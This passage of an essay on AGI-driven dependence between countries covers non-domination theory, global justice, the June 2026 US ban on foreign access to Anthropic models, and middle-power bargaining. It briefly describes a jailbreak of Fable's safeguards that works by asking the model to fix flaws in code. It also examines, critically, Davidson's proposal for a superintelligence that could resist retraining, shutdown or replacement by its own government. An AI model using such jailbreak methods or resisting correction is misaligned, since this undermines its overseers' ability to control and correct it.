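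*Gradual Disempowerment* also points out that redistribution gives a state leverage over the people it supports, a problem that may be even more serious between countries. Suppose the leading state sends Valdia's government enough money each year to cover its whole budget. The government would then depend on the leading state instead of Valdians' taxes, so it would have more reason to please its donor than its voters. If the leading state paid Valdians directly, their government would still need their taxes, but Valdians would still depend on the leading state.

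Countries have some bargaining advantages over individual citizens. Valdia already has a police force, a border and diplomats, whereas millions of citizens have to organise before they can bargain. The leading state also can't arrest a foreign parliament without starting something close to a war. A country that owns something scarce may therefore keep its influence longer than its workers keep theirs, though its government might not use that influence for their benefit.

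### The case that wealth is enough

Most of what people want would cost only a small share of a vast economy. Suppose world output grows a thousandfold and the leading state keeps 99% of it. Other countries would share the remaining 1%, which is ten times what the world produces today. That could pay for good food, housing, medicine and education for everyone, provided these things didn't depend too heavily on land or other inputs in fixed supply.

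Extra income also seems to matter less as people get richer. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. On that assumption, the tenfold rise in Valdians' incomes, from $8,000 to $80,000, would already give them half the benefit of a hundredfold rise to $800,000. A family that can cure its children's diseases might reasonably care little that foreigners own most of the solar system.

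The argument is strongest for the poorest people. Drago and Laine cite a World Bank estimate that 73.5% of people in the Democratic Republic of Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Many Congolese parents would presumably give up some of their government's influence abroad for ten times that income and a much better chance that their children survive. They might not feel they were giving up much, because one citizen has little effect on national policy in a democracy and even less under a dictatorship. An independent government can also treat its people worse than a foreign supplier would.

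In Drago and Laine's best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone has a great standard of living but people without capital can no longer change the wider world. They think something important would be lost, but call this outcome "far from the worst future we could imagine".

However, the argument assumes that people must choose between wealth and influence, when they may be able to have both. A foreign government's power to withhold Valdia's medicines is not what makes them cheap. The leading state could let Valdia build its own factories, or sell it the model weights outright, and Valdia might still keep much of the increase in income. Someone who ranks health far above influence has reason to accept Valdia's position only if independence would make people much poorer or sicker.

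The argument also depends on the wealth lasting. If there is a 2% chance each year that the leading state cuts Valdia off, the chance that it does so at least once in 35 years is about 51% (1 − 0.98^35). By then Valdia may be unable to go back to its old economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. After a generation of AI doctors, Valdia might have few human ones, and suddenly losing access to AI could leave it worse off than when its average income was $8,000. Even a Valdian who cared only about money and health would therefore want some insurance, such as stockpiled medicines or a second supplier.

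### Is a kind master still a master?

Philosophers in the republican tradition (which is unrelated to the American party) think people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their standard example, a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom is only the absence of interference, as a familiar view holds, those slaves have a good deal of it, which many people find hard to believe. On the same view, Valdia seems free because the leading state hasn't interfered with it.

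The republican alternative is freedom as non-domination, an idea that Philip Pettit has done most to develop. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, sets out Pettit's definition. One party dominates another to the extent that it

1. can interfere,
2. with impunity and at will,
3. in choices that the other is in a position to make.

The leading state meets all three conditions. It can cut Valdia off, Valdia has no court or parliament that can hold it to account, and the threat applies to choices Valdians would otherwise make for themselves, such as how to tax companies or teach history. For Pettit, freedom requires both open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with near impunity.

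*The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) applies the idea to whole peoples. A benevolent colonial government might protect its subjects from one another and provide for them well, but they would still be unfree because only its goodwill would keep it doing so. Pettit wants benefits that would continue even if the powerful became indifferent or hostile. For individuals, he suggests an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Valdia's trade minister would probably fail an equivalent test when meeting the official who renews the licence.

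Defenders of the older view, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that it can already explain what is wrong with a master's power, because people are less free the more likely somebody is to interfere with them. If the leading state will almost certainly renew the licence, Valdia has lost almost no freedom. But Valdia could make renewal almost certain by agreeing with everything the leading state says. Hamilton's example is a spouse who praises a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst. The flattery makes an outburst less likely, but it doesn't make the spouse any freer. To answer this, Carter and Kramer have to count the options the spouse gives up, such as speaking frankly and being left in peace. That brings the two views closer, although they still differ over a master who would never interfere, whatever anyone said.

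Domination comes in degrees, because it depends on how freely the stronger party can interfere and how little it would lose by doing so. The standard is therefore not impossible to meet, even though the United States could already ruin many small countries if it chose to. If three rival states sold equally good AI, none of them could do much harm by refusing to supply Valdia. If Valdia made a part that the leading state's chip factories needed, that state would risk losing the part by refusing. Valdia's dependence becomes domination mainly when there is no other supplier and Valdia has nothing to withhold in return, which is why a monopoly is worse than ordinary dependence on imports.

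The idea is harder to apply to dictatorships. If Valdia were one, the leading state might renew its licence only if it held elections, and many Valdians might welcome this. On Pettit's view, only states that represent their people have a valid claim against domination by others. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, objects that dominating a state also means dominating its people, because it takes away their power to decide how they will be governed. On Gädeke's view, making individual Valdians freer wouldn't justify taking that power away. The people of a dictatorship could then be dominated by both their own ruler and the leading state, and removing one wouldn't free them from the other.

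Philosophers known as relational egalitarians, including Elizabeth Anderson and Samuel Scheffler, make a similar complaint for a different reason. They care more about whether people relate to one another as equals than about how much each person has. A tenfold rise in income wouldn't satisfy them if Valdians had to petition for things that citizens of the leading state could demand as a right. This ideal less obviously applies to people who live in different countries and never meet. That objection is easier to answer in Valdia's case than in most, because officials in the leading state would be making everyday decisions about Valdians' lives.

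### What would the leading state owe Valdia?

Unlike domination, which concerns who has power, distributive justice concerns who gets what. Philosophers disagree about whether the standards of distributive justice that apply inside a country also apply across borders.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members as much as possible, a rule he called the difference principle. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he declined to apply it between countries. He thought rich peoples should help societies that are too burdened to support decent institutions, but only until those societies can manage their own affairs. He gave the example of two countries that start out equally wealthy. One industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls saw no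 reason to tax the first for the benefit of the second.

On this view, the gap between Valdia's income and the leading state's isn't unjust in itself. But Rawls's example depends on each people having made its own choices, and Valdia didn't choose to have no AGI. Rawls's first principle is that peoples are free and independent, and that others should respect this. A Rawlsian could therefore accept the income gap and still object to a licence that let the leading state write Valdia's laws.

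Thomas Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) argues that people owe each other equality only if they share a government. A state forces its citizens to obey laws made in their name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. People owe foreigners only basic humanitarian help and respect for their rights. At $80,000 a year, Valdians would need little humanitarian help. But if the leading state decides what Valdian doctors may do and how Valdia may tax, it looks increasingly like a government that Valdians never elected. The more it governs them, the harder it is to use Nagel's argument to deny them equality. Nagel suspected that global justice could come only after powerful and unjust global institutions had formed, because people would then have institutions to make legitimate.

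In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Charles Beitz argues that countries already cooperate closely enough, through trade and investment, for the difference principle to apply worldwide. AGI would be a good example of such cooperation, since developers train models on text from many countries and run them on chips made with Dutch and Japanese equipment. Under a global difference principle, the leading state would have to justify not adopting an arrangement that would make the world's poorest people twenty times richer, even if Valdians are ten times richer under the existing one.

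Thomas Pogge, in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), relies on the less demanding premise that people shouldn't harm others. He argues that rich countries harm the poor when they impose trade and property rules that foreseeably cause severe poverty and could be changed at modest cost. One such rule lets whoever controls a country sell its resources, even if he took power by force. If Valdia has no severe poverty left, Pogge's main complaint largely stops applying there. It would apply again if patent rules kept cheap medicines from a poorer neighbour, or if a dictator could trade the country's minerals for AI police.

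These four views differ more about Valdia's share of the wealth than about its dependence. Beitz would probably object to its share, while Rawls, Nagel and Pogge might accept it, depending on how the gap arose. All four would find it difficult to ignore Valdia's dependence once the leading state uses it to set Valdia's rules. In *What is a Free State?*, Laborde and Ronzoni (2016) argue that non-domination explains the connections between injustice inside countries and injustice between them better than the existing cosmopolitan and social liberal accounts do. That seems right for Valdia, whose government may stop answering to its people because it has to answer to the leading state. But non-domination gives much less guidance on how to divide resources that nobody controls yet.

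### Resources that nobody owns yet

A leading state could argue that its people deserve what its AI earns because they built it, but nobody built the sun or the asteroids, and no country has an obvious claim to them. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, countries can't claim sovereignty in space, and space exploration should benefit all countries, although lawyers disagree about whether a company may keep what it mines there.

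The theories disagree sharply about who may claim resources in space. Beitz argues that if people had to agree on rules without knowing which country they would live in, they would share natural resources, because nobody deserves to be born above an oil field. The same reasoning applies at least as well to sunlight in space. Equal shares per person would give the United States about 4% of it, compared with the 90% that Forethought's dominant leader would own. Nagel's view implies no duty to share, because there is no government over the solar system. John Locke's theory of property lets people claim unowned things if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A leader that took 90% of the sun's energy would hardly meet the second half of that condition, even though the remaining 10% would be enough for everyone else.

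The argument that wealth is enough is unusually strong here, because even 1% of the sun's energy would be over ten million times what the Earth now receives. People in other countries would have little need for a larger share. They could still object that whoever arrived first had decided everyone's share, including the shares of future generations who might want far more than anyone can use today.

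### Control before shares

The promise in the space treaty hasn't helped poor countries much so far. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) cites it as a warning for AI, along with agreements on genetic resources. Under those agreements, poorer countries supply material for research but usually don't receive their share of the resulting products. According to Wiaterek and Snoeij, governments in the "global majority" (Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West) emphasise control over AI and their sovereignty as AI economies. Even the word "sharing" may reflect dependency, because it implies that the benefits belong to whoever hands them out. Wiaterek and Snoeij also compare sharing AI benefits to foreign aid used to win influence, and think it might reshape the world order more, since fewer middle powers could offer an alternative source of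 AI.

Writers from the global majority made similar arguments long before AGI seemed close. In 1965 Kwame Nkrumah, the first president of Ghana, defined neo-colonialism as the condition of a state that is independent in theory but whose economy, and therefore policies, are directed by outsiders. Valdia could become such a state. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that Western AI often doesn't suit African problems, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software. On this view, free medical AI could save lives and still do lasting damage if it put local developers out of business.

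Someone who needs a doctor today might see it differently. A government that asks for control over AI may want to protect its people from a foreign power, or it may want the same power over them for itself. In Valdia, which holds free elections, voters could at least decide how much income to give up for more independence. Under a dictatorship, more national control over AI might leave ordinary people with no more say than before.

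## How could other countries keep access to the best AI systems?

Valdia is imaginary, but in June 2026 the US government did cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two best models for 18 days. Countries that want to avoid another cutoff need either something the United States wouldn't want to lose or another source of good AI.

### The ban of June 2026

Anthropic first showed its Mythos model in April to a small group of industry partners, advertising its skill at cybersecurity. Around the start of June it extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On 9 June it released two new versions (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Only trusted partners received Mythos 5, while anyone could use Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology.

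Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that sorting customers by nationality would have been impractical because they all share one cloud service.

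The Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order could apply even within Anthropic's own offices. The US government had previously applied these controls to chips and the tools that make them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

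The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which researchers at Amazon had found. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes the security executive Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, calling the government's response "way out of line" with its contents. Concern about foreign access may also have been a motive. In an interview with Leicht for 80,000 Hours, the host Tom Reed mentions a Wired report that officials were partly reacting to Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that they alleged had ties to China.

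The government also temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing its newest model, GPT-5.6, to the public. In the last week of June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 30 June letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence for either model. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

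Anthropic made concessions to get this result. It promised to look for security risks, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fortune (2026) reports that the company would also give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release. Anthropic had also trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

Allied governments seem to have responded mainly with words. At the G7 summit, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that both sides would benefit if Europeans could safely use the best models, as GenAI Community's *The G7 AI Debate Is a Strategic Warning for Europe* reports. Kaufmann (2026), in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, describes a push for new European partnerships and investment. The ban had come sooner than even pessimists expected. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario that a group of AI researchers had published only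 days before, put such a cut-off in 2029, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*

The ban leaves little doubt that the US government controls access, since the order made no exception for allies and took effect within hours. But it is weak evidence of how harmful losing frontier AI would be. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so no hospital depended on it yet, and customers could go back to the previous model. Americans also lost access, which gave the government a strong reason to settle the matter quickly.

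A ban that left Americans with access would be more worrying than the June ban. Leicht argues in the interview that the June ban didn't breach "access parity", the principle that an ally should get whatever the American market gets, because no market had Fable 5. That describes the outcome fairly, but the order named only foreigners, and the first companies to get Mythos 5 back were American. If AI companies learn to check their users' nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans keep access. The published accounts don't mention any ally trying to negotiate renewed access, so we can't tell from the ban whether that would work.

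On 16 October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

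These exemptions partly favor the wrong kind of access for a country that wants independence. Beijing could switch off a website at any time, but it couldn't recall a model already running on someone else's servers. Such a country's independence therefore depends heavily on how freely China licenses new open-weight models.

### Carnegie's four worlds

How much a cut-off would hurt a country depends on what it could use instead. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, describes four possible worlds that differ in how fast frontier AI improves and in the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives.

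| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Chokepoint World is the scenario closest to an AGI monopoly. One company or a small group has systems that nobody else can easily recreate. The leading labs have learned to prevent distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output, and the United States has kept its lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict access to the best systems. Winter-Levy and colleagues think a middle power's best option in this scenario may be to control something in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off.

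If the best AI systems offered a large advantage but progress were slow, Washington could sort countries into tiers, and a middle power would have time to move up, for instance by tightening its security. The Biden administration set a precedent when it drew up export rules that let only a favoured group of countries import large numbers of advanced chips (Leicht, *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*). The US government later rescinded the rules.

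Access is much less of a problem if the best AI is only slightly more useful than the next best. With fast progress, every country could get nearly the best AI, but those whose companies and public services were slow to reorganise would fall behind. With slow progress, they would have longer to adapt, and a supplier that cut off a customer would mainly lose a sale. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that adapting frontier AI to government and business is the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead.

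In December 2026, progress is fast and the premium is small when measured in time, at about three or four months. That looks closest to Transform or Die. But a three-month lead might be plenty in a cyberattack, and the same lag means a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. Fast progress may also widen the leader's advantage if it comes from spending ever more on compute, which would move the world towards Chokepoint.

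Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that supply-chain leverage is worth having in almost every future, and most valuable in the worst ones. They cite Taiwan, which would be worse off today if it hadn't invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Taiwan's example suggests that the reward can be large, but a country that started now might not have four decades to build similar leverage.

### What other countries could bargain with

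The table gives rough judgements on eight levers. Unlike the other seven, open-weight models reduce other countries' need for the leader without putting any pressure on it.

| Lever | Who holds it | How soon it would work | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea | Months for chips, years for equipment | Until the leader can make its own |
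| Industrial capacity and data | Germany, Japan, South Korea, Italy, India | Years | Until the leader has rebuilt its industry around robots |
| Hosted data centres | Places with spare energy and quick permits | At once, but only after a year or two of building | While compute is scarce |
| Market access | The EU, India, Japan | Months | While AI companies need foreign sales |
| Investment | Norway, Gulf states, Japan | Before the money is paid | Until AI companies can fund themselves |
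| Diplomatic and military support | Allies with bases or influence | Quickly in a crisis | While the leader has a serious rival |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with the chips to run them | At once | While developers keep publishing good ones |
| Turning to China | Countries with something China wants | Years, though the threat is immediate | While China stays near the frontier |

**Chips and equipment.** Chip equipment is the best-known source of leverage, but withholding it works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's sales to the United States, American data centres would keep running, and chip factories would keep using their existing machines until those needed servicing. An embargo would restrict the leader's growth over several years, which might be too late once an intelligence explosion had begun. Taiwan could act faster by withholding finished chips, but it relies on American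 support against China. The United States could also retaliate against ASML, whose most advanced machines use light sources made in California. In Kaltheuner's summary of *Europe 2031*, ASML is Europe's only leverage until it is eventually seized.

**Industry.** Leicht expects AI to work mainly by making existing factories and armies more productive, so an ally could contribute by adding industrial capacity. Suppose China has twice America's capacity. To match China's output, American AI would have to raise productivity twice as much as Chinese AI. If German and Japanese factories doubled the capacity on the American side, equally good AI would be enough. Leicht thinks a US government that was only narrowly ahead in AI would offer model access and security guarantees in exchange for that capacity. The argument weakens as the lead grows, because a leader with vastly better AI could build the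 factories itself.

**Data centres.** In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht's most immediate proposal is that countries trade compute for access. AI companies need more data centres than they can quickly build in the United States. A country would offer perhaps a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years and ask for the same models that American customers get. A large site usually takes 18 to 24 months.

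Leicht would make these deals with companies rather than with Washington, because agreements with the US government tend to spread into other subjects. In December 2025 American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with the UK, and OpenAI later backed away from part of the associated data centre plans, citing energy prices and copyright. A company with contracts and billions of dollars at stake abroad would lobby its own government for an exemption from restrictions on access. Leicht makes this claim only about ordinary commercial models. He expects access to the most dangerous models to depend mostly on whether a country meets American security standards, including on ties to China. A host country that lost access anyway would still have the building, and if it took control of the chips it could run open-weight models on them.

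**Markets and investment.** Tom Davidson, in a plan for middle powers published by Forethought, notes that the more a country uses frontier AI, the more AI companies would lose by cutting it off. But the country would also lose more, so heavy use is a risky way to gain leverage. Leicht notes that technology companies long accepted European rules because the European market is so large, but that this leverage has lately begun to fail. Market access is also least useful when compute is scarce, because a company that loses its European customers can sell the same computing time to someone else. Hosting data centres is most useful during such a shortage.

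Davidson also suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies once they go public, in return for guaranteed access to their systems. The companies might agree, but shareholders can't overrule a government order restricting exports.

**Diplomacy.** The United States already offers its allies a trade through its Pax Silica initiative. According to Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica*, the initiative invites them to share in American software and AI infrastructure in exchange for their chip manufacturing, critical minerals and advanced production. This is some evidence that the US government thinks it needs these allies, although it barred all of them from Fable 5 a few months later.

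A country with its own copy of a good open-weight model can't lose it to an export order. Barczentewicz argues in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that "good enough" models under European control would reduce outsiders' leverage but wouldn't replace frontier models. Getting a weaker model to do a hard job can take so much expert effort that using a frontier model costs less overall. Frontier models also help to train and supervise smaller ones. Leicht adds that newer models need a lot of compute to run, so a country could have the weights and still lack the chips to use them widely.

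**Turning to China.** Davidson thinks this bargaining needs a credible alternative to the United States, and that China is the only one. If China offered its best models and the United States didn't, allies could sell their chips and equipment to China instead. Davidson admits this is far outside what politicians now consider. It is also a dangerous threat for Japan or Taiwan to make, since they would be arming the country they most fear. The threat might still have some effect if Washington thought there was even a small chance they would carry it out.

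These levers would work better if countries used them together, because a country bargaining alone can expect the United States to offer its neighbour a better deal. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they could preserve some freedom of action. Some members would lose more than others, however. The Netherlands would lose ASML's sales and face American anger, while Spain or Canada would gain access without either, so a coalition would have to compensate the members who took the risks. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), thinks that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that AI will make this worse.

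Leicht advises countries to bargain early because their terms will worsen as AI gets more powerful. American officials may also feel some urgency. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the United States as having a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads, thanks to its lead. Waiting will hurt the United States if open models keep up, since it will have less to offer each year, but it will hurt American allies if the frontier premium grows, since their threats will carry less weight.

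### Davidson's two-stage plan

In Davidson's default scenario, American companies build superintelligence, the United States produces perhaps 99% of world output, and middle powers cannot resist it. The plan to prevent this has two stages.

In the first stage of Davidson's plan, middle powers keep as much economic and military strength as they can during the intelligence explosion. They help the United States against China, insist on access to frontier AI in return, and build factories, robots and batteries that become more valuable as AI improves. Davidson doesn't recommend that they build frontier models. Late in the process, they might also demand kill switches to disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

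The second stage is insurance in case the first stops working. While they still have leverage, middle powers demand that superintelligence, once built, refuse to attack other countries or otherwise interfere with their sovereignty, or to help the United States (or China) do so. It could still make Americans enormously rich. In Davidson's optimistic case, the United States loses very little by agreeing, because conquering its allies isn't an important American goal. Giving up the option would also win their cooperation and reduce the danger that they attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

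Davidson concedes that a promise of this kind may require "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". An AI that refuses to attack Britain does not protect it if the US government can retrain the AI, switch it off, or build a stronger one that obeys. For the promise to be binding, any attempt to do these things would have to fail, as would any attempt to change the law or bomb the data centres. The AI would need enough military and political power to defeat its own government permanently. Few Americans would accept that, and if the AI had other faults, nobody could correct them.

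Verification would be just as hard. Inspectors could perhaps confirm how a company had trained a model, but they would also have to show that no combination of people and other AI systems could ever overpower the model. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war, and foreign inspectors would have to make that prediction about another state's most secret systems.

The plan would also leave the AI to decide what counts as interference. Invading Valdia clearly would, but refusing to renew its licence unless it dropped a tax might not, and Valdians had most reason to fear that kind of pressure. Davidson suggests a stronger version in which superintelligence also guarantees other countries equal access to frontier AI. That would address the licence problem, but it would require the United States to give up far more. Other countries would also depend on an AI that Americans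 had designed instead of on American goodwill.

Davidson expects that in any realistic version, people would hand over control gradually, with no clear moment when they could no longer take it back. A weaker promise could still be useful along the way. If military AI refused to attack allies and replacing it took a year, those allies would have some warning, provided they could see the replacement happening and could still respond. The second stage would then depend on the first having partly succeeded, so Davidson wants middle powers to start now with modest demands, such as seeing the rules that govern AI inside the US government and having military AI obey international law.

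### Mutual dependence or vassalage?

Davidson and Leicht both want American AI in European factories, because Europe and the US would then depend on each other. The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks this would make Europe much weaker. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, and that bargaining power comes from having alternatives. A factory rebuilt around one company's model no longer has an alternative. She also argues that long-term contracts rarely survive a change in circumstances.

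Economists often model bargaining by assuming that each side gets what it could earn elsewhere, plus half of the extra value the deal creates. Suppose a German manufacturer and an American lab can together earn 100 a year. Without the deal, the manufacturer would earn 40 with another supplier, and the lab would earn 20 by using its chips for something else. The deal creates an extra 40, so the manufacturer gets 60 and the lab 40.

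Some years later, the manufacturer has fitted all its machines and records to the lab's model and would earn nothing if the lab left. The lab could still earn 20 elsewhere. The deal now creates 80 more than the two would earn apart. When they renegotiate, they split that 80 evenly, so the manufacturer gets only 40 and the lab gets 60, although neither has become more productive.

Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, says Europe has already been in this position with American technology platforms. European companies built businesses on American search engines and app stores because stores and apps needed each other, but there were two app stores and two million apps, so each store could do without any particular app. An industrial AI model would also process a company's designs, prices and correspondence, and Caffarra doubts that all of this would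 stay in Europe, even if the contract required it. Caffarra also rejects the term "middle power", saying it makes Europe a supplicant before the negotiation starts.

According to Caffarra, Leicht answers that integration makes it hard for either partner to leave. In the example, if the lab also had nothing to gain by leaving, the two would split the 100 equally. That might happen if the lab had built expensive systems that worked only in this factory. But a large lab has thousands of customers and a manufacturer may have one AI supplier, so Caffarra is probably right that the manufacturer would usually find it harder to leave.

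Her argument is weaker on what to do instead. She wants Europe to own its computing infrastructure and points to open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, that have narrowed the gap with the best American models. This works well if the advantage of using frontier models stays small. If it grows, manufacturers with inferior models may lose their customers, as in Leicht's account of protectionism, and would then have little profit left to keep.

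Both could be partly right. If the manufacturer kept an open-weight model tested and ready, and could earn 30 with it, its share would rise from 40 to 55 even if it kept using the American model. A government could encourage this by requiring important companies to keep their data in formats other models can read and to practise switching. These measures would cost money every year, and they would protect companies less as the American model's premium over open-weight models grew.

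### The case for sovereign AI

Advocates of "sovereign AI" usually mean something broader than a national ChatGPT. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, uses the phrase for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in its own interest. Its recommendations include specialising in one or two parts of the supply chain, blocking foreign takeovers of strategic companies, and trading special capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models. The paper even considers deliberate alignment with the United States or China the most coherent route to sovereign AI for many middle powers. Leicht could agree with most of this.

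The main disagreement is over whether these countries should build a frontier model. Leicht opposes any single middle power trying, because it would lack the compute, energy and talent. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he estimates that a coalition of rich democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years. The coalition could afford this, since the yearly cost would be roughly 0.4% of the combined annual output of the EU, UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. But the project would have no obvious customers, and the United States might try to stop it with tariffs or by withholding chips.

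Leicht doubts that countries would save much money by staying a few months behind the frontier and publishing the results. A project that did all its own research would cost nearly as much as a frontier project and never have the best model to sell, while one that relied on copying would fail if the leading labs hid their work. The plan also wouldn't help in the case people most fear, where a lead of a few months is enough to become permanent.

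Leicht nevertheless concedes to advocates of a sovereign model that, if the frontier matters as much as some people expect and the United States is as unreliable as the June ban suggested, a country can be certain of access only if it has its own AGI. Every other strategy is a bet that open models will keep up, that much of the profit will go to AI's users, or that the United States will keep its promises. He thinks a country that makes enough hedged bets would probably be fine.

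guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that middle powers first pool the leverage they already have and use it to negotiate for access. If that failed, they would at least have an alliance on which to build the $500 billion project. The order makes sense financially, because a failed negotiation costs much less than a failed model. The drawback is that a few years of negotiating could use up the time in which catching up was still possible.

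### Countries with nothing to withhold

Most countries have no company like ASML and couldn't contribute to a $500 billion project. Leicht expects low-income countries to have particularly little leverage and thinks their move into skilled digital work may not help because AI threatens that work first.

Some countries could develop a niche. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026). That would make it useful to every chip company, but it would probably be easier to replace than a maker of lithography machines, and ten years may be too slow. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, lists roles that don't require a place in the supply chain, such as evaluating models independently or helping rival powers verify agreements. These roles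 could give a small, trusted country some influence, but few countries could fill them.

Open-weight models are the most practical protection for other countries. A health ministry in Malawi could download one, run it on local computers and keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decided. The model would be months or years behind the frontier, but its medical advice would still be far better than having no doctor. The ministry would need chips and reliable electricity, which cost less than a frontier model but are still expensive for Malawi. Several poor countries could share a regional data centre or negotiate as a group for lower prices.

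Competition between suppliers would also protect these countries while it lasted. In what Leicht calls a mercantilist world, the great powers treat AI like oil and want to sell as much of it as possible, so a country needs only enough income to pay. Under an AGI monopoly in Chokepoint World, even countries that could pay might not get access. A poor country would then have only the models it had already downloaded and whatever the leading state chose to share.

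## How could the gains be shared, and why would the leader share them?

A dominant country could help everyone else a great deal at little cost to itself. Suppose the leading state produces 99% of world output and all other countries together produce 1%. Giving away 1% of its output each year would roughly double everyone else's income. Of every $100 produced worldwide, the leader would keep $98.01 instead of $99, and the others would have $1.99 instead of $1.

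The gift has this large an effect only in a very unequal world. If the leader produces a share *s* of world output and gives away a fraction *g* of that output, other countries' income rises by a proportion g × s / (1 − s). The table shows the effect of a 1% gift.

| Leader's share of world output | Rise in everyone else's income |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 73% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 9% |
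| 99% | 99% |

Sharing the gains becomes more affordable for the leader as other countries lose the means to bargain for a share. A leader with half of world output may still need foreign factories and allies, but people in other countries would barely notice its gift. If the leader had 99%, it might no longer want anything from those people, even though it could transform their lives.

Sharing can also be unpopular even when it costs the leader little. Voters in the leading state would have their own uses for the money, especially if AI had taken their jobs. Their government might also worry about what a rival would buy with its share. That worry makes little sense for most purposes if the leader has 99% of world output, since the other countries together would still have only about 2% even after the gift, but it might be quite reasonable if the leader has 60%.

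### Chips, models or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three things a leader could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and the money that AI earns. Each addresses the loss of income, security and a say in decisions differently.

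| What the leader shares | Who gets it first | Who can take it back | Main security risk | Which loss it mainly repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources: compute, data, training, know-how | Local developers and universities | The supplier, if it provides computing over the internet; nobody, once people have learned the skills | Somebody trains a dangerous model | Say, and income more slowly |
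| Access to models | Companies, public services and households | The supplier, unless recipients hold the weights | Misuse, for example in hacking or biological weapons | Income, through cheaper services |
| Money | Governments, funds or households | The payer, until it has paid | Low, though money can buy chips or weapons | Income |

Sharing development resources increases a country's independence the most. A country with its own chips and engineers can decide what its AI doctors may do, within the limits of the models it can build or adapt. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could subsidise compute for developers in poor countries or pool it, much as European countries paid jointly for the particle physics laboratory CERN.

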